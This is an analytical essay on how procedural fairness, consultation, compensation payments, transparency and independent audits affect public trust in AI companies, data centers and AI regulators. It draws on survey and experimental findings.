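| Feature | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians listened | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politicians listened and explained | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| The decision matched what the participant thought most people wanted | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
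| The decision matched the participant's own opinion | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

Listening to people raised their compliance and trust a little over a third as much as giving them the decision they preferred, and their satisfaction about a tenth as much. People gave politicians no measurable credit for following the majority, so a government that defends an AI law by saying that most voters want it shouldn't expect this to console those who oppose it.

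A gain of 1.2 points is equivalent to 12 points on a 100-point scale, about three times the average effect of procedure in the 27 main Swedish experiments. The wording of the story probably explains much of the difference. In it, politicians said they had closely followed a wide debate and frequent opinion polls, while the comparison group read about a rather poor process. In real disputes it is usually less obvious whether politicians have listened. Even in this experiment, participants who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than other participants did.

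The second study followed a real dispute in a well-off Swedish municipality of 34,000 people. Shortly after the 2010 election, its politicians proposed to save money by reorganizing the schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. About 500 people signed a petition against the plan, and after months of argument the politicians compromised by including fewer schools. Esaiasson and colleagues questioned 214 of the petitioners before the decision and again afterwards. At first 95% had a negative opinion of the proposal. After the compromise, 47% were satisfied and 53% were not.

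These parents had all watched the same politicians go through the same process. Yet the satisfied ones rated the politicians about 1.7 points more responsive on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for how responsive each parent had thought them beforehand. Satisfied parents also came to think better of local democracy, while disappointed parents' opinion of it hardly changed. Most of the link between satisfaction and a better opinion of local democracy disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far parents felt heard. A good result seems to have made people feel heard, which in turn improved their opinion of the authority.

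One weakness is that, to protect parents' privacy, the researchers did not record whose school the compromise had spared. They used satisfaction as a substitute, but some parents may have been satisfied because they felt heard.

### Consultation without influence

If disappointed people doubt that officials listened even when they did, officials who only pretend to listen take a considerable risk. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger found that people who keep getting unfair results can react worse when they have had a chance to speak than when they haven't. He called this the frustration effect. Someone who wasn't consulted can suppose that officials didn't know what she wanted, but she can't explain their decision that way once she has told them.

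In an online experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium, the political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested whether consulting citizens affects political support, meaning goodwill toward politicians and the system. Some participants read about a decision that politicians had made in the usual way, and others read that the politicians had first asked a panel of ordinary citizens for advice. Compared with those who read about the usual process, participants had more political support when the government adopted all of the panel's advice and less when it rejected the advice. The participants had not sat on the panel themselves, and nearly everyone would be in the same position if a government set up a citizens' panel on AI.

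Officials can reduce this risk by giving people real influence or by admitting how little influence they are offering. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters approved a measure that bars the city from offering data center developers tax incentives without a public vote, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026). The UK government dropped its preferred option after its copyright consultation, so creators at least saw that their replies had some effect. A regulator that has already decided to test AI models could honestly ask the public what it should do with the results, as long as it doesn't present this as a consultation on whether to test.

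### Public input on AI

AI companies have tried consultation on a small scale. In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. That October, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project reported a more direct test, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a small model on the principles with broad agreement. About half of these overlapped with the company's own principles, and the public put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The model was about as capable as a comparison model and showed less social bias in testing.

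Anthropic kept its own list of principles rather than adopting the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants, found broad agreement, and changed some passages where people disagreed. The Collective Intelligence Project held its Global Dialogues the same year. In July 2026 Davies proposed a permanent place for citizens in the United Nations' discussions of AI governance.

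These projects let people comment on AI and sometimes influence how a chatbot behaves, but not decide whether a company should build a more powerful model or when it should release one. People who complain that nobody asked the public are mainly complaining about those decisions.

No study seems to have tested whether these exercises changed trust among people who did not take part. A large effect would be surprising, because a thousand participants are about one in 340,000 Americans, and few others will have heard of the projects.

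Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, can influence people who did not take part when a public vote makes the assemblies well known. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked about 160 citizens, nearly all chosen by lot, to recommend a voting system. Their proposal won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% it needed. Researchers surveyed voters and found that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal. But well-informed voters may have liked the proposal for other reasons, and nobody has yet put an AI company's plans to a referendum.

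AI could make it cheaper to consult many more people. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, describe an AI tool that helps residents prepare for hearings about data centers. They also cite the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helped more than 5,000 people in Britain find common ground. In their own early tests, five people who used an ordinary AI assistant to study the evidence mostly accepted its answers without checking the sources. In the new tool, two characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, instead argue about the same evidence. The executive left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities, and some of the 15 people who tried the tool thought the characters were simplified or biased.

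Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and someone who distrusts AI companies could also reasonably object to one of them running a debate about the industry.

### Paying the neighbors

Payment compensates people for harm, so it should work best on complaints about results. Data center developers have tried it in many forms. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, about 0.02% of the $43 billion that a nearby data center will cost. Meta funded $50,000 bonuses for teachers in a Louisiana parish, and Compass Datacenters spent $15 million on an animal shelter in Texas.

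In June 2026 the UVA National Security Institute surveyed more than 3,200 people, of whom 2,642 opposed a local data center or had no opinion. It asked those 2,642 to imagine that a company was negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for all residents, and to say how large the rebate would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000 overall, $25,000 among people with household incomes between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 among people with higher incomes. The institute calculated that a $10,000 rebate for everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

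If everyone meant what they said, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17% to between 50% and 59%, depending on whether the median includes people who asked for more than $1 million or refused any sum. Many people would still be opposed, since 22% of the nonsupporters wanted more than $1 million.

A later poll was less encouraging for developers. In October, Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data center near them. Most refused any amount. Among the rest, the median was again about $10,000, but some entered the maximum of $999,999, which raised the average to $146,000.

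Opinion may have hardened over the summer, and Heatmap explicitly let respondents refuse any sum. The offers also differed. The June question described a rebate the local government negotiated, while the October question described cash in exchange for a data center. People may find it easier to accept money their representatives bargained for, which would fit Swiss residents' bad reaction to a surprise offer over nuclear waste.

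In a real case in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint offered almost exactly the median price: $10,000 to each of about 4,500 households if it could build a data center for Amazon. Most residents rejected the offer, the township refused permission, and NorthPoint sued, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NEPA Says No to $10K Checks* (2026). Residents called the money a bribe, eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026) reports. Some opponents live in a resort with two golf courses and a few ski slopes, which fits the University of Virginia's finding that richer people ask for more.

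Residents had reason to see the offer as a bribe, because it depended on the project going ahead. Distrust could also make a large payment look worse than a small one. In the experiment Cole describes, people thought data center developers were more likely than other builders to break promises and hurt the community. Someone who believes this may well ask what the company is hiding if it can afford to pay so much.

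Communities also sometimes pay for their own benefits through lost taxes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that local governments increasingly give developers tax breaks in return for contributions to a community fund. If a tax break saves a developer $90 a year for ten years, the fund must receive at least $900 for the community to break even. A council that announces a $20 million fund without mentioning the taxes it gave up makes the process less fair to make the result look better.

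What the money buys may matter too. The University of Virginia researchers randomly assigned people to four conditions and measured their views before and after, to learn which kinds of investment the public would prefer. An overview that the UVA National Security Institute published in October describes this design but not the findings. Questioning the same people twice makes small changes easier to detect, because it removes differences between people that have nothing to do with the investment. However, the experiment can't show whether residents would rather choose the investment themselves unless one of the conditions lets them choose. Maryland has moved a little in that direction. The governor's energy office told counties to write wish lists for developers, though officials rather than residents would write them.

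Rules may win some of the support that developers hope to gain through payments. The AI Policy Institute found that opposition to a data center dropped when the project came with AI safety guardrails, which suggests that some opponents want a kind of control that the developer's money doesn't give them.

### Paying for training data

A license for training data could settle both parts of a creator's complaint by giving her a fee and a chance to refuse. In practice, her publisher often makes that choice. In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, sold Microsoft access to its authors' work. Informa was paid as the rights holder, but some authors complained that nobody had told them about the deal.

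Also in 2024, HarperCollins did ask some of its authors for permission, offering them $2,500 a book for a three-year license to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft. One of them, the writer Daniel Kibblesmith, refused publicly and called the offer abominable. By the standards of procedural fairness, the process succeeded even though he refused, because he could say no and the publisher said it would license only the books of authors who agreed. Whether the authors who refused felt fairly treated would be a better measure of such a scheme than how many signed.

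Peukert's compulsory license, which creators could not refuse, would probably be more acceptable to the Australians in the focus groups than to the British authors. A government might therefore choose a scheme that satisfies most voters but angers the people whose work it covers.

Payment works poorly for personal posts. Suppose AI companies put $1 billion a year into a fund for everyone whose posts they had used, and 500 million people qualified. Each would get $2 a year. Someone who objects to not being asked might find $2 more insulting than nothing, and might have to hand over more personal details to collect it. Asking people before using their posts would make more sense.

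Paying creators might raise the wider public's trust in AI companies, but this is still a guess, since most people are only observers of the dispute over training data.

### Openness

Publishing more should raise trust if the truth is better than people suspected and lower it if the truth is worse. There is evidence of both. Neighbors of wind farms who thought the developer was open rated the planning much fairer, and labeling GM food seems to have reduced opposition to it in Vermont. But in 2013, the public administration researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found from similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea that government transparency did little for trust and sometimes reduced it. The negative effect was stronger in South Korea.

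According to Esaiasson and colleagues, de Fine Licht's (2014) experiments on transparency produced the expected benefits only when the text participants read used the word "transparency". People may reward an organization more for being called transparent than for what it reveals. If so, an AI company could gain trust from a press release about its openness while a competitor that published extensive test results gained none.

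Disclosing incidents first also makes a company look worse. If one company reports twelve incidents in which its models escaped their restrictions and another reports none, many readers will think the first company is more dangerous, although it may just be looking harder for incidents. Requiring all companies to report would make the comparison fairer, but it might still lower trust in the whole industry, at least until people got used to the numbers.

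The most useful disclosures let people check whether a promise was kept. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed people involved in data center disputes, and the most consistent complaint from water utilities and environmental advocates was that data centers do not report their water use in a standard form, so nobody could compare what a building used with what its developer had promised. The federation also studied ten agreements between developers and local governments, and had to file public records requests to get nine of them, partly because confidentiality clauses keep such agreements secret. Ending nondisclosure agreements, as Microsoft has done, helps residents learn about a project, but residents also need figures from the finished building.

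The same applies to AI. A searchable list of works in the training data would let a photographer check whether a company had kept its word, even if she didn't like what she found.

### Independent checks

Few people can judge the results of an AI safety test, so publishing the results helps most people only if someone they trust reads them. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey about building data centers, in which 72% trusted government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 26% trusted big technology companies. Only 44% trusted the Trump administration, which runs the EPA. Trump voters (69%) and Harris voters (74%) trusted the agencies almost equally.

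Climate Power advocates for stronger environmental policy, and naming a familiar agency in the question probably helped. The answers still suggest that many Americans can trust a technical agency while distrusting the politicians in charge of it. This is more encouraging for a public AI regulator than Navigator's poll, in which only a third picked a new federal agency. People may find it easier to trust an agency that already has a record. A government could therefore give AI testing to an existing agency with a good reputation, though the agency could damage that reputation if it lacked the skills.

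People also want the checks to be compulsory. The Rainey Center, a policy research group, asked voters about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to cover the cost of powering their data centers. The pledge had 56% support, but 61% wanted Congress to make it law and only 15% thought the voluntary promise was enough. Some voters seem to support the pledge while doubting that companies will keep it.

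The main objection to independent checks is that they may be independent in name only. Disclosing who pays an auditor doesn't solve this. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more honest when they no longer depended on the factories for their pay, which suggests that changing who pays them is a better remedy.

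### Trust and trustworthiness

The subtitle of MacCoun's review calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". The findings give officials a reason to treat people decently, but they also show how officials can win consent to bad decisions. A government that had already decided to approve a dangerous model because its maker was an important donor could still hold courteous hearings, say that it had followed the debate closely and explain its decision at length. In the Swedish immigration experiment, statements and explanations like these raised trust by more than a point out of ten, and it made no substantial difference whether politicians had approved the plan or dropped it. The story gave participants no information about whether either decision was wise.

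AI makes this problem worse because few people can judge the decisions themselves. If they use the fairness of the procedure as a clue, as Lind and van den Bos argued, a skilled imitation of fairness will mislead them where they most need reliable guidance. The frustration effect protects them only partly, because they have to notice that their advice made no difference. Residents of Potters Bar could see from the plans that the building was as big as before, but a citizen who asked for stricter testing of a model might never find out whether officials had done it.

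One view is that governments should aim for institutions that deserve trust, whatever the effect on polls. According to Flanders and Nungsari, Busuioc and Maggetti (2026) argue against treating more trust as a goal in itself and favor calibrated trust, which depends on accountability and on an institution's demonstrated trustworthiness. For example, the AI regulators in two countries might both have a trust rating of 50 out of 100, although the first catches most dangerous models and the second misses most of them. A publicity campaign that raised both ratings to 70 would leave the public no better at telling good oversight from bad. Publishing an independent review of each regulator might raise the first rating to 70 and lower the second to 30. Average trust would stay the same, but people in the second country would have a reason to demand a better regulator.

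On this view, an experiment in which disclosure lowers trust may be good news if people had trusted the institution too much. Measuring trust alone can't show whether they had, so researchers would also need separate evidence of how well the institution performs.

It also makes sense to prefer procedures that a bad institution would find hard to copy. A dishonest regulator can hold a listening session as easily as an honest one. It would have more trouble publishing its tests for others to repeat, committing in advance to which test results would stop a release, or letting someone else choose its auditors. These measures are less pleasant for officials than a hearing, which is partly why they are evidence of a regulator's honesty.

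An institution can deserve trust and still not get it. The disappointed Swedish parents gave their politicians little credit for a compromise that spared some of the schools, and a regulator that needs engineers to report problems this year can't wait decades for its record to earn their trust. A government that adopts fair procedures only to gain trust may also drop them when the polls don't improve. Nagin and Telep want the police to treat people fairly because it is right in itself, and that reason would still hold whatever the polls showed.
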